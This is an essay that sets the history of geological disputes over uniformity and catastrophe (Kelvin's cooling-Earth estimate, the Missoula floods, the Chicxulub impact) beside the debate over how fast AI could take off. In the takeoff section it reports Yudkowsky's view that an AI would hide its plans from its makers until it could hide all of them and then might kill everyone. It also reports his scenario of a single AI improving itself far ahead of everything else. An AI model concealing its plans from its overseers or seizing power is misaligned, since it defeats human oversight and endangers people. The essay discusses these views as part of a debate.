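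Mines get hotter with depth, and heat flows from hot rock to cold, so the Earth is losing heat. Kelvin argued that it must once have been much hotter, and Thomas Henry Huxley quotes his reasoning in *Geological Reform* (1869). A moderate heating of the surface within the last 20,000 years could explain the warmth underground, but no geologist believed this had happened. An earlier heating would need to have been more intense, and the most intense one that seemed reasonable was one that melted the whole globe.

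In 1862 Kelvin had calculated how long a molten Earth would have taken to reach its present condition. He assumed that it had solidified at the same high temperature throughout, that its surface then stayed cool, and that heat escaped only by conduction through solid rock. He also assumed that the rock conducted heat equally well at every depth and that nothing inside the Earth produced new heat. On those assumptions,

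t = T² / (πκG²)

where t is the time since the Earth solidified and T is its starting temperature relative to the surface. G is the rate at which temperature now rises with depth, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took T as 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit, G as one degree for every 50 feet and κ as 400 square feet a year. The result is about 98 million years. Because the properties of hot rock were uncertain, he allowed a range of 20 to 400 million.

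He also argued that because tides slow the Earth's rotation, an extremely old Earth would once have spun much faster. And the Sun, if it was simply a hot body using up its heat, had almost certainly not shone for 500 million years. These limits were a problem for anyone whose theory required unlimited time. Darwin had estimated that the sea needed more than 300 million years just to wear down the Weald, a district of southern England whose rocks date from only a small part of geological history.

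The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than ten times Kelvin's upper limit. His algebra was correct, but two of his assumptions were wrong. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that if heat moved more easily through the deep interior than through the surface rocks, the Earth could be billions of years old. Hot rock deep in the Earth flows very slowly and carries heat upward. Physicists discovered radioactivity in 1896 and soon found that it produces heat inside the Earth.

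Movement in the Earth's interior did more to invalidate Kelvin's figure than radioactive heat did, although popular accounts often give radioactivity all the credit. In his model, only roughly the outer hundred kilometers would have cooled much in 100 million years, and radioactive heat in that layer would not have changed the answer greatly. Radioactivity was still essential to overturning the figure, because it gave geologists a way to date rocks directly. Kelvin's estimate for the Sun failed because nuclear fusion supplies far more energy than any source he knew.

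Kelvin's range of 20 to 400 million years allowed for uncertainty in the numbers he put into the equation, but not for a process that the equation left out. The growth model for AI research has the same weakness because it leaves out the need for experiments.

Kelvin was nevertheless right that the Earth began hot and has been losing heat. Its radioactive elements have also been decaying, so uniformity of state fails for the planet as a whole. Strict uniformity of rate is doubtful too, because a hotter Earth had more energy to drive volcanoes and movements of the crust. Uniformity of law survived, and Kelvin's own argument depended on it.

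### Huxley's clock

Huxley, a biologist who was then president of the Geological Society, defended the geologists in 1869. He first asked whether they needed more time than Kelvin allowed. Fossil-bearing rocks were at most about 100,000 feet thick. Laying them down over 100 million years would take about 1/83 of an inch of sediment a year, and nobody could show that sediment had collected more slowly. Biologists had no independent measure of time and relied solely on geologists for their belief that species changed slowly.

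He then questioned Kelvin's assumptions. More ice at the poles, for example, might speed up the Earth's rotation by more than the tides slowed it. He compared mathematics to a mill that can grind only what people put into it, and wrote that "pages of formulæ will not get a definite result out of loose data." He also suggested that chemical reactions inside the Earth might produce heat that Kelvin had left out. He was wrong about the reactions but right to suspect an unknown source of heat. He was also too ready to believe that 100 or 200 million years would be enough.

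In *On Geological Dynamics*, Kelvin replied that his target had been modern followers of Hutton who treated "no prospect of an end" as a basic maxim. Huxley had little wish to defend that maxim. He thought few geologists still believed in absolute uniformity, and he criticized Hutton and Lyell for refusing to reason back beyond the oldest layered rocks. He saw no reason to stop there if present causes were a guide to the past.

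Huxley also denied that uniformitarians and catastrophists had to disagree. He asked his audience to imagine a clock whose mechanism moves steadily but whose hammer strikes suddenly. Someone could set the hammer to explode a barrel of gunpowder or release a flood, and to strike at irregular times and with varying force, and the mechanism would still be perfectly regular. Two schools of clock theorists might then arise, "one studying the hammer and the other the pendulum".

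The clock shows that regular causes can produce catastrophes, so evidence of a catastrophe refutes the claim that change is always slow, but not the uniformity of law or even of process. It also illustrates Whewell's point about short records, since a person who watched the clock only between strikes would have no reason to expect one. But the comparison does not show whether the Earth has a mechanism that produces catastrophes, or how often it acts. To learn that, geologists needed to find either the mechanism or traces of earlier catastrophes.

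Huxley called his own position evolutionism and expected it to absorb both uniformitarianism and catastrophism. Evolutionists would try to work out the Earth's whole development from the properties of matter, as a biologist traces the growth of a chick in an egg. He credited Immanuel Kant with founding this approach, in a theory of how stars and planets had formed from scattered matter. Huxley kept the catastrophists' idea that the early Earth had been very different and its forces perhaps much stronger. He also accepted the uniformitarian view that small causes could have large effects over a long time, and the rule that geologists should exhaust known causes before turning to unknown ones. He thus kept the uniformity of law, treated the uniformity of process as a starting point for research, and gave up the uniformity of state. He thought the rate of change had to be discovered separately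 for each period.

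## How geology came to accept rare catastrophes, 1923 to the present

J Harlen Bretz, a geologist at the University of Chicago, found what he took to be traces of a catastrophe in eastern Washington State. The plateau there is basalt, a dark volcanic rock, under a thick cover of loess, a fine windblown soil. The soil is missing across long tracts, which local people called scablands, and the bare rock forms a maze of canyons, flat-topped hills and dry waterfalls. *The Missoula and Bonneville floods* (O'Connor, Baker and colleagues, 2020) puts the area of the whole landscape at 30,000 square kilometers, about the size of Belgium.

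### Bretz's flood

Around 1909, while teaching high-school science in Seattle, Bretz became curious about the region. A new government map showed a huge dry waterfall with no river leading to it, and nobody at the local university could explain it. Starting in 1922, he returned with parties of students and spent eight summers in the field (Baker 2008, *The Spokane Flood debates*).

Bretz found that water had removed loess hills averaging 200 feet high from more than 400 square miles. It had spilled across the ridges between valleys in hundreds of places, and he later noted that some of those ridges stood 300 to 400 feet above the valley floors (Bretz, 1969). It had also dug closed basins up to 135 feet deep into solid basalt. Gravel hills more than 100 feet high were shaped like the bars that form on a riverbed, so the water must have covered them.

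Most geologists thought that a glacier had blocked the Columbia River and forced it across the plateau, where it slowly cut the largest canyon, Grand Coulee. But the water had overflowed one valley after another, which a river slowly cutting its own valley would not do. In his second paper of 1923, Bretz concluded that it was "a debacle which swept the Columbia Plateau", using Playfair's word for the torrents he rejected. Bretz seems to have expected trouble, since his first paper avoided mentioning a catastrophe. Baker (2023) points out in *J Harlen Bretz* that by the second paper Bretz had tenure and an editor's post at the *Journal of Geology*, so he could approve the paper himself.

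In 1925 Bretz proposed a test. All the water from the scablands had to drain through the Snake and Columbia valleys, and if those valleys showed no sign of a great flood, his hypothesis was wrong. He traced the evidence all the way to Portland, Oregon, where the flood had built a delta of 500 square kilometers. At Wallula Gap, a narrow passage that all the water had to go through, he estimated that the flood had stood more than 200 meters above the modern river.

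His colleague D. F. Higgins then calculated the flow with the Chezy equation, which engineers use for rivers and canals:

v = C√(RS)

Here v is the speed of the water and S is the slope of its surface. In a wide channel, R is roughly the depth of the water, and C depends on how rough the bed is. Multiplying the speed by the area of the channel's cross-section gives the discharge. Higgins found a speed of about 10 meters per second and a discharge of nearly 2 million cubic meters per second, almost ten times the average flow of the Amazon.

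### The missing water

Bretz could not say where so much water had come from. He considered a sudden warm spell that melted the ice sheet to the north, and a volcanic eruption under the ice, of the kind that causes floods in Iceland. By December 1926 he favored the eruption.

The following month the Geological Society of Washington gave a whole meeting to his theory. Most of the audience worked for the United States Geological Survey, and several had prepared criticisms. James Gilluly calculated that neither a warm spell nor an eruption could have supplied the water. W. C. Alden, who had never visited the scablands, objected to the volume of water and to the idea that all the channels had formed at about the same time.

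Oscar Meinzer, who had worked in the region, thought that the Columbia River, swollen by meltwater, had cut the channels one after another. But four outlets from a single basin have floors at about the same height. Water would normally abandon the higher outlets as it deepened the lowest, so the matching heights suggest that it poured through all four at once. Meinzer had to suppose that later ground movements had happened to bring the floors level.

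Gilluly was right to reject both of Bretz's proposed sources. But his calculation was not evidence against the flood itself, which the landforms independently supported. Whewell had argued in the 1830s that geologists should judge the strength of a past cause from its effects. By that standard, Bretz had the better case in 1927, even without a source for the water.

Joseph Pardee, who was in the audience, knew of a possible source for the flood. In 1910 he had described Glacial Lake Missoula, which formed in western Montana when the ice sheet blocked a river valley. The lake held as much as 2,000 cubic kilometers of water and, at the rate Higgins had calculated, would have emptied in less than two weeks. But Pardee raised only a minor point about the piles of broken rock below cliffs. Bretz later suspected that Pardee had considered a flood himself and that Alden, his supervisor, had discouraged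 him.

In 1942 Pardee published evidence that the lake had drained suddenly. On its old floor at Camas Prairie he had found ripples like those on a sandy streambed, but made of gravel. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *How did the Channeled Scablands Form?* gives their height as 30 to 50 feet. Only very deep, fast water could have made them, and *Catastrophic Flood Features at Camas Prairie, Montana* credits Pardee's paper with helping to turn opinion in Bretz's favor. In 1965 an international party of geologists toured the area and sent Bretz a telegram that ended "We are now all catastrophists." Baker dates general acceptance to the 1960s, after further fieldwork and a better understanding of how such floods erode rock.

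The theory changed again in 1980, when Richard Waitt of the Geological Survey argued that about forty layers of flood silt in southern Washington recorded about forty separate floods. Geologists now think that more than forty occurred near the end of the last ice age, roughly 18,000 to 14,000 years ago, and that many others came earlier. Ice is less dense than water, so a lake that rises to about nine-tenths of the height of an ice dam can start to float it. Water then escapes underneath, widens its path and drains the lake, after which the glacier advances and the lake refills. Much like Huxley's clock, this steady process produces sudden catastrophes. This explanation also gave the floods a cause that people can observe today, on a smaller scale, wherever glaciers dam lakes.

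### Whether Lyell's influence was to blame

The usual explanation for Bretz's reception, given by National Geographic (2017), is that geologists had followed Lyell for almost a century in assuming that change was gradual, so they treated a giant flood as heresy. Rampino, in *Reexamining Lyell's Laws*, likewise describes the evidence for catastrophes as a challenge to long-standing dogma.

The timing is a problem for this story. Dresow argues that strict uniformitarianism never dominated geology outside Britain and was a minority position in the United States when Bretz was working. By the late nineteenth century, geologists were preoccupied with mountain ranges such as the Alps, where huge sheets of rock lie folded over one another. Lyell's theory, in which land mostly moved up and down, did little to explain such ranges. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess, who wrote the leading synthesis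 of the period, allowed for massive floods and large movements of the crust. In 1895 the American William Morris Davis wrote that uniformitarianism, reasonably understood, was "not a rigid limitation of past processes to the rates of present processes".

One of Bretz's teachers at Chicago, Thomas Chamberlin, believed that a contracting Earth went through periodic upheavals. Edward Berry, a convinced uniformitarian, complained in 1929 that a single protest could not shake Chamberlin's tradition, which he called "firmly established". The Geological Survey had no founding commitment to Lyell either. *Revisiting Clarence King's "Catastrophism and Evolution" (1877)* (Eldredge, 2019) discusses how King, the Survey's first director, weighed Lyell's doctrine against Cuvier's two years before he took the post.

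How widely geologists accepted Chamberlin's theory is less certain. Dresow, in *The great heart of nature beats*, suspects that a 1952 description of periodic upheavals as the "prevailing" theory was an exaggeration. A geologist who accepted upheavals lasting millions of years could still dislike the idea of a two-week flood, particularly if it reminded them of Buckland and Noah. Prejudice against floods may well have hurt Bretz, but that prejudice need not have come from Lyell's authority.

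Dresow dates Lyell's revival to the 1940s, when some geologists began to call for a return to him. In 1944 the herpetologist Karl P. Schmidt praised uniformitarianism in a poem, which Dresow (2026) reprints in *Terrible uniformitarian poetry*. The second part of Dresow's essay on the revival, which the philosophy blog Extinct published in May 2026, takes its title from a slogan of the time, "Long live Lyell and his doctrine of uniformitarianism!" Dresow argues that the revival gave "uniformitarianism" a new meaning, the constancy of natural law, which nobody in the 1830s had thought distinctive of Lyell. If so, Gould was wrong to trace the confusion he described in 1965 to a trick of Lyell's, since much of it was only about twenty years old.

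Bretz therefore met his strongest opposition while Lyell's reputation was low and won acceptance while it was recovering. The common story fits the next major dispute somewhat better, because that dispute began after Lyell's reputation had recovered.

### The iridium layer

In 1956 the paleontologist M. W. de Laubenfels suggested that a giant meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. He had no deposit to offer as evidence, and few of his colleagues paid much attention. The evidence later came from a project with a different purpose.

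Near Gubbio in Italy, a layer of clay about a centimeter thick lies between limestone from the end of the Cretaceous, the last period of the dinosaurs, and limestone from the start of the Tertiary. Nearly all the Cretaceous species of foraminifera, tiny shelled sea creatures, disappear at this boundary. Lyell had attributed the change in fossils between the Cretaceous and the Tertiary to an enormous stretch of time missing from the rock record. Walter Alvarez, a geologist at Berkeley, wanted to know how long the clay had taken to settle.

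His father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, suggested measuring its iridium. This metal is scarce in the Earth's crust, because most of it sank into the core with iron, but more common in meteorites. If meteorite dust falls at a steady rate, a layer that took longer to form should contain more iridium. Lyell's shell clock had also relied on a uniform rate.

With the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, they reported the result in *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (1980). Iridium rose to about 30 times its background level at Gubbio, and by factors of about 160 in Denmark and 20 in New Zealand. Steady dust could not reasonably explain so much. They considered a nearby exploding star, but this should also have left plutonium-244, and they found none. They proposed an asteroid instead and estimated its mass, M, from the iridium:

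M = sA / (0.22 f)

Here s is the iridium under each square centimeter at Gubbio, about 8 billionths of a gram, A is the surface area of the Earth, and f is the fraction of iridium in a typical primitive meteorite, about half a gram per tonne. The factor 0.22 is the share of the debris they assumed had spread around the world, based on the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The result is nearly 400 billion tonnes, the mass of a body about 7 kilometers across. Combining this with other estimates, they settled on a diameter of about 10 kilometers, give or take 4. They thought dust from the impact had blocked sunlight for several years, so that plants died and the animals that depended on them starved.

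Critics replied that volcanoes can also bring iridium to the surface. In 1984 Bruce Bohor and colleagues reported that quartz grains from the boundary in Montana had sets of closely spaced parallel fractures. Geologists knew such grains from impact craters and nuclear test sites, and ordinary eruptions do not produce them. The quartz was independent of the iridium, so a volcanic explanation now had to account for both.

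### The crater and its date

The theory still lacked a crater, as Bretz's had lacked a source of water. Glen Penfield and Antonio Camargo, two geophysicists working for Mexico's state oil company, had already found a large circular structure under the coast of Yucatán. They described it as a possible impact crater at a conference in 1981, but few of the people looking for the crater noticed.

Alan Hildebrand, a graduate student, looked for the crater by studying the debris. A layer at the boundary in Haiti was unusually thick and contained drops of once-molten glass, so the impact had probably been nearby. In 1991 he and his colleagues, now including Penfield and Camargo, identified the Yucatán structure as the crater and named it Chicxulub after a local town. It is about 180 kilometers wide and lies beneath roughly a kilometer of younger rock. Quartz in rock from old oil wells had the same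 kind of fractures.

The crater could explain the extinction only if it had formed at about the same time. In 1992 Carl Swisher and colleagues dated the crater's melted rock and the Haitian glass by measuring the decay of radioactive potassium into argon, and found that their ages matched within the margin of error. In 2013 Paul Renne and colleagues used an improved version of the method to date the extinction to about 66.04 million years ago, and found that the impact happened within 32,000 years of it.

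In 2010 Peter Schulte and 40 colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that the impact had triggered the extinction. Opinion had changed greatly over thirty years as the iridium and quartz showed that something had hit the Earth, the crater showed that it was large enough, and the dates connected it to the extinction. Geologists accepted Bretz's flood more because of its mechanism, and most did so before it had been precisely dated.

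### The Deccan eruptions

The main remaining dispute is about the role of volcanoes in western India. The Deccan Traps lavas erupted over less than a million years, before and after the extinction, and the eruptions may have released enough gas to change the climate. The Princeton paleontologist Gerta Keller has long argued that these eruptions were the main cause of the extinction.

In 2019, two groups published precise but conflicting dates for the eruptions in the same issue of *Science*. Blair Schoene and colleagues dated zircon crystals from layers between the lava flows and found four large pulses of eruption, one of which came tens of thousands of years before the extinction. Courtney Sprain and colleagues dated the lavas themselves, found no separate pulses, and calculated that about three quarters of the lava had erupted after the extinction. Lava that erupted afterward cannot have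 killed the dinosaurs. But magma can release much of its gas before the lava reaches the surface, so the volume of lava is an imperfect guide to the harm done at the time.

Pincelli Hull and colleagues therefore looked at the climate. Their 2020 study of ocean sediments and fossils found that volcanic gases had probably warmed the world by about 2°C, but that the warming ended well before the extinction. In 2024 Lauren O'Connor and colleagues found evidence of a sharper change in fossil peat from the United States. Temperatures there fell by about 5°C some 30,000 years before the extinction, probably because of volcanic sulfur, and recovered within about 10,000 years. In 2025 Thomas Westerhold and colleagues used regular cycles in the Earth's orbit to match phases of eruption with the climate record in ocean sediments (*Earth orbital rhythms links timing of Deccan trap volcanism phases and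 global climate change*).

Andrew Flynn and colleagues reported in 2025 that rocks in New Mexico from the last few hundred thousand years before the impact contain a variety of dinosaurs, different from those living farther north at the time. This is evidence that dinosaurs, at least in western North America, were not in the long decline one might expect if the eruptions had severely weakened life on land. Most of the world has no comparable record. The eruptions clearly affected the climate, but the case that they were the main cause of the extinction is weak. They may have strained some species over a long period, leaving them more vulnerable to the impact, or slowed the recovery.

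### What geologists accept now

Derek Ager, a British geologist, had argued for rare catastrophes before anyone found the iridium. In *The Nature of the Stratigraphical Record* (1973), he compared the history of any part of the Earth to the life of a soldier, with "long periods of boredom and short periods of terror". He mostly meant familiar events, such as hurricanes and underwater avalanches of mud. A storm that comes once in many centuries can deposit more sediment in a day than builds up between such storms, and it can also remove the sediment that had built up. Ager called these catastrophes periodic, meaning that they recur, and his argument does not require regular intervals.

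Most geologists now combine parts of both nineteenth-century positions. They assume that natural laws are constant and explain most rocks by ordinary processes such as erosion and volcanic activity, but they expect the rates of those processes to vary widely. They also accept that a few rare events have had very large effects. *Discorditarianism*, an article published by the Geological Society of America in January 2026, describes a revised catastrophism, without its earlier biblical associations, as an important part of how geologists now interpret layered rocks. It adds that "uniformitarianism" has come to mean something close to a preference for simple explanations.

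Rare events account for more of the total change in some processes than in others. In 1960 M. Gordon Wolman and John Miller compared the size of river floods with their frequency. Huge floods move a great deal of sediment but are so rare that, in many river basins, floods that recur at least once every five years carry about 90 percent of the total. The scablands are at the other extreme, shaped mostly by rare floods. In 1915, before anyone knew the age of Grand Coulee, the geographer Karl Oestreich saw no sign that the canyon had decayed since the water left it.

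## The dispute over AI takeoff, 1965 to 2021

Bretz and the Alvarezes could study physical traces in canyons and clay, but people arguing about AI takeoff had to reason from mechanisms and from the history of other things, because the event in dispute had not happened. I. J. Good, a British statistician, described the basic mechanism in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

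Good's claim that self-improving machines would cause an intelligence explosion is open to question. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10 percent better, the second 5 percent, the third 2.5 percent and so on, because good ideas get harder to find. The machine could redesign itself forever and end up only about 21 percent better than it started. Good's argument also leaves open how long the explosion would take, and whether it would happen inside one machine or across a whole economy.

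### One machine or a whole economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, debated these questions in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later published them as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter more than almost anything before it. They disagreed about "foom", in which an AI improves itself until it is far ahead of everything else. Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate. Hanson thought there was less than a 1 percent chance that a single AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky put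 the chance at more than 10 percent.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most of the world's industries. He thought anyone who would doubt this plan needed a reason to believe the same story about an AI.

Hanson also gave a real example, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools and led a team that did so for years. In 1968 they showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up without gaining a dominant position. Hanson argued that a few key insights are rarely enough, because a useful tool also needs thousands of small ones, which usually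 come from a large community of builders and users. Competitors also copy one another, and he thought easier copying was the main reason farming and industry had spread their gains more widely than the earliest forms of life had.

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools had fed back too weakly into his team's ability to make more tools, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own program would be improving its own ability to make improvements. In his analogy, a wheelbarrow pushed at constant speed covers the same distance every hour, but if its speed were proportional to the distance it had already traveled, that distance would grow exponentially.

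This illustration supports a weaker conclusion than the one Yudkowsky drew. In exponential growth each doubling takes as long as the last, and economies already grow roughly this way. An explosion needs stronger feedback, equivalent to a γ above 1 in the growth model described earlier. Yudkowsky said that progress would be flat below some threshold and explosive above it, but he had no measurements showing which side a real AI would be on.

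Hanson also expected fast change. He thought the next great speedup in the economy would take a few years at most, after which output would double every one to four weeks or so. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

### Trends against causes

Hanson based his forecast on earlier transitions to faster growth. He counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, human beings 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. He thought their spacing suggested that another might be due, but put the chance that the pattern would fail at between a quarter and a half.

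Yudkowsky objected to forecasting the effects of AI from past cases. He accepted that past cases are often the best guide, for example to how long a familiar kind of project will take, which people tend to underestimate. But he thought they become unreliable when the causes behind them change. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, depended on engineers who thought at human speed. If minds a million times faster took over the work, he expected progress to speed up, though he would not say by how much.

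Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) quotes a later passage in which Yudkowsky calculates that such minds, running a million times faster than human ones, would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds. If a doubling took 1.5 years and required only thought, they would complete one in about 47 seconds. Alexander adds that other inputs, such as factories and experiments, would then set the pace because they would not run a million times faster.

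Hanson argued that whether a comparison is deep or superficial depends on its purpose. A hammer and a mask may have similar colors and textures, which matters to someone choosing wall decorations but not to someone working out how hard the hammer is to carry. To understand a sudden increase in growth, he preferred concepts that economists had tested over decades to Yudkowsky's concept of "optimization", which few other people had used.

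Yudkowsky replied that one can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates either because it has killed other people or because one knows what it does to nerves and muscles, and that the second method works even if nobody has ever drunk it. He also thought that calling brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" came close to assuming the conclusion. His own example of a complete break was the first molecule that copied itself. Someone who had watched the universe until then would have seen nothing similar, although the laws of physics stayed the same.

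Sedgwick had made much the same point against Lyell when he said that constant laws can have new results if matter combines in new ways. This is a good reason to distrust a trend after its causes have changed, but it does not show that a particular causal model is better. Yudkowsky wondered how the two methods had done in the past when they disagreed, and admitted that he could not think of a case.

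Kelvin used a causal model to estimate the age of the Earth in his dispute with the geologists. His estimate was far too low, but he was right that the planet had cooled. One case cannot establish a general rule, but this one fits Yudkowsky's policy of drawing only loose conclusions from causes and avoiding exact numbers.

### Christiano's definition and his argument

Hanson had expected the first human-level AI to consist of scanned and simulated human brains. Machine learning advanced much faster than brain scanning, so his version of the gradual view became somewhat less relevant. Paul Christiano offered a different version in February 2018. On the same day, Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, published a collection of arguments for a sudden jump near human-level AI. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) said that she found none of them very compelling, but that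 she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the subject gave such a jump a substantial chance.

Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubled over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. If output grew by 10, 15, 25 and 35 percent in successive years, it would more than double over the four years, and the takeoff would count as slow even if output doubled again the next year. If growth jumped from 3 percent a year to 100 percent, the takeoff would be fast. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

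Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of most inventions is easier to make than the invention itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will make it first. He therefore expected AI that could raise growth to 50 percent a year to arrive some years before AI that could raise it to 100 percent.

The doubtful part of Christiano's argument is the condition that the worse version must be almost as useful. A car with 90 percent of the power of a better one is nearly as useful, but a bridge that reaches 90 percent of the way across a river is useless. The argument works if AI is like the car over the whole range that matters.

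His terms also caused confusion. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems change the world before the strongest ones exist, so large effects may come sooner than in a fast takeoff. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that the name leads people to confuse smooth progress with late progress, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead of "slow" and "fast".

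### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* tried to find out how common sudden jumps in progress had been. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. It classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate discontinuities and jumps of at least 100 years as large ones.

This measure depends heavily on the previous rate of progress. An overnight doubling in performance counts as about 70 years of progress if performance had been improving by 1 percent a year, but as only one year if it had been doubling annually. At the faster rate, a moderate discontinuity requires a single step of about a thousandfold, and a large one requires a factor of 2 to the power of 100, or roughly 10³⁰. Some measures of AI have improved very quickly, so a study of this kind could find no large jump in them even if a single new system changed a great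 deal.

AI Impacts had examined 37 technological trends by April 2020. Its *Discontinuous progress in history* reports ten events that clearly caused large jumps and another five that caused moderate ones. Some jumps came from crossing a threshold. Airplanes had been improving for years, but the record time for crossing the Atlantic fell abruptly in 1919, when an airplane much faster than any ship first made the crossing without stopping. Other jumps had little practical importance. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 40 kilometers into the air, far higher than anything before it, but it was not much use as a weapon. The list does not include AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that people often describe as a sudden breakthrough.

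AI Impacts found ten events in 37 trends, but it offers this result only as a loose upper limit on how often jumps occur in similar trends, not as evidence that 27 percent of technologies jump. One event can affect several trends, and the researchers had deliberately chosen trends that they thought might contain jumps.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere examined 50 technologies, a sample he considered random enough, and judged that 12 of them, or 24 percent, had plausibly had a big discontinuity. That figure depended a good deal on his judgment. He counted the transistor, for example, but critics pointed out that the type he had in mind was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and that the cost of computing kept falling at about the same rate when it appeared.

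Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind safety plan, accepted 24 percent as a reasonable estimate of the chance that a technology makes a big jump at some point in its history. The forecast about AI was narrower, because it required a jump close to human-level ability. If a technology develops over a hundred years, with a 24 percent chance of a jump at some point and the same risk in every decade, the chance in any one decade is less than 3 percent. Shah also thought that researchers had probably found many of the easy improvements in sixty years of work on AI. He put the chance of a jump close to human-level ability well below 5 percent, before allowing for the possibility that his whole way of thinking was wrong.

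His adjustment is correct if human-level ability is an ordinary point on the curve. Yudkowsky thought it was a special point, and no one can determine from a base rate whether he was right.

### The conversations of 2021

In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in an online chatroom, joined by Shah and several others. MIRI published the transcripts with very little editing. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that growth would rise in stages. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone, perhaps within seconds.

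He had several reasons for thinking the economy would give no warning. Regulation would keep useful systems off the market for years, and a laboratory's newest prototype would be well ahead of anything on sale. An AI that could hide most of its plans from its makers would have good reason to wait until it could hide all of them. He accepted that every invention has forerunners, but argued that a forerunner with 95 percent of the ideas might have less than 10 percent of the effect. For example, he said, no cryptocurrency had used nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions.

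Christiano thought Yudkowsky was choosing unusual cases. Batteries, solar panels, microscopes and most measures of AI improve a little every year, and anyone who did not expect this would be constantly surprised. The Wright brothers could make a breakthrough with a tiny team because the first airplanes were worth so little that hardly anyone else was trying. AI was already attracting a lot of money, and Christiano expected its progress to get smoother as the field grew.

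Human evolution was the hardest precedent for Christiano to explain. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* identifies size as the chief difference, with human brains three or four times larger. Yet humans build nuclear reactors and travel to the Moon, while chimpanzees do nothing even a tenth as impressive. Evolution had selected our ancestors for making hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same abilities were enough for physics. Yudkowsky concluded that a fairly small change in design can produce a very wide range of new abilities, and that AI researchers might come across a similar change.

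Christiano replied that evolution had not selected for scientific ability. Chimpanzees gain little from being better at technology, so simple improvements could remain unused for a long time. AI companies want their systems to be useful and would not leave such improvements unused. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales rise from almost nothing to millions, which could not happen at a company that had cared about sales all along.

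Yudkowsky granted that deliberate effort would change the curve, but he did not think it would make the curve smooth. He argued that, whatever evolution had been selecting for, its results showed that very general intelligence was possible and that a chimpanzee-like brain was not far from it.

Alexander also tried converting evolutionary time into AI time. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about 7 million years ago, and animals have been evolving for roughly 500 million years. The same fraction of AI's history, counted from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, is about one year, which would probably be too short for the four-year doubling that Christiano expected. Alexander called the comparison forced, and by the end of the exchange he was persuaded that human evolution should be given little weight.

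That seems right about the timing. Human evolution is good evidence that gradual changes in a brain can have enormous effects, but it happened only once, so it cannot show how often such thresholds occur. Nobody knows how to convert a million years of natural selection into months of engineering.

Much of the conversation was about which comparisons to allow. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that someone in 1800 could have learned almost nothing about the power of a nuclear bomb from the history of steam engines and telescopes, because that power depends on nuclear physics. Shah thought that history should still provide the starting estimate. He said one can safely bet that a stranger's house has no fake skeleton hidden in it, then consider a skeleton more likely on learning that the owner loves Halloween. He had not yet learned anything about AI that called for a large change in his estimate.

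Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested that old cases could also show how often people have great insights and what mistakes they make in forecasting, even if the technologies had little in common.

Alexander calls swapping convenient precedents "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky had similarly complained, in a passage Hanson quotes in *Foom Debate, Again*, that there is no limit to the number of possible analogies and that everyone has a different favorite, though by 2021 Yudkowsky was using quite a few analogies himself.

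### The labels and the physicists of 1870

The names "gradualist" and "catastrophist" seem to have entered the debate as a pair on September 28, 2021, when Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, tried to summarize the conversation in a paragraph. In his summary, catastrophists believed that evolution had stumbled on a core of general reasoning, after which our ancestors "went from banana classifiers to spaceship builders". They expected an even sharper change with AI. Gradualists believed that human brains had merely become good enough for culture to accumulate, and that culture had built the spaceships. They expected AI to speed up changes in society, possibly harming people, but without a sudden break.

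Tallinn suggested that the two sides consider how long AI would depend on human culture. The catastrophists would have the better case if AI could soon learn directly from the physical world, and the gradualists would if it had to work through human institutions and knowledge for another decade or more.

He did not mention geology, and the main arguments of Good, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano do not rely on it. No group of researchers defends a theory of AI takeoff based on Lyell or Cuvier. The shared vocabulary also fits poorly in one respect, because Cuvier described a series of revolutions separated by long quiet periods, while people expect takeoff to happen only once.

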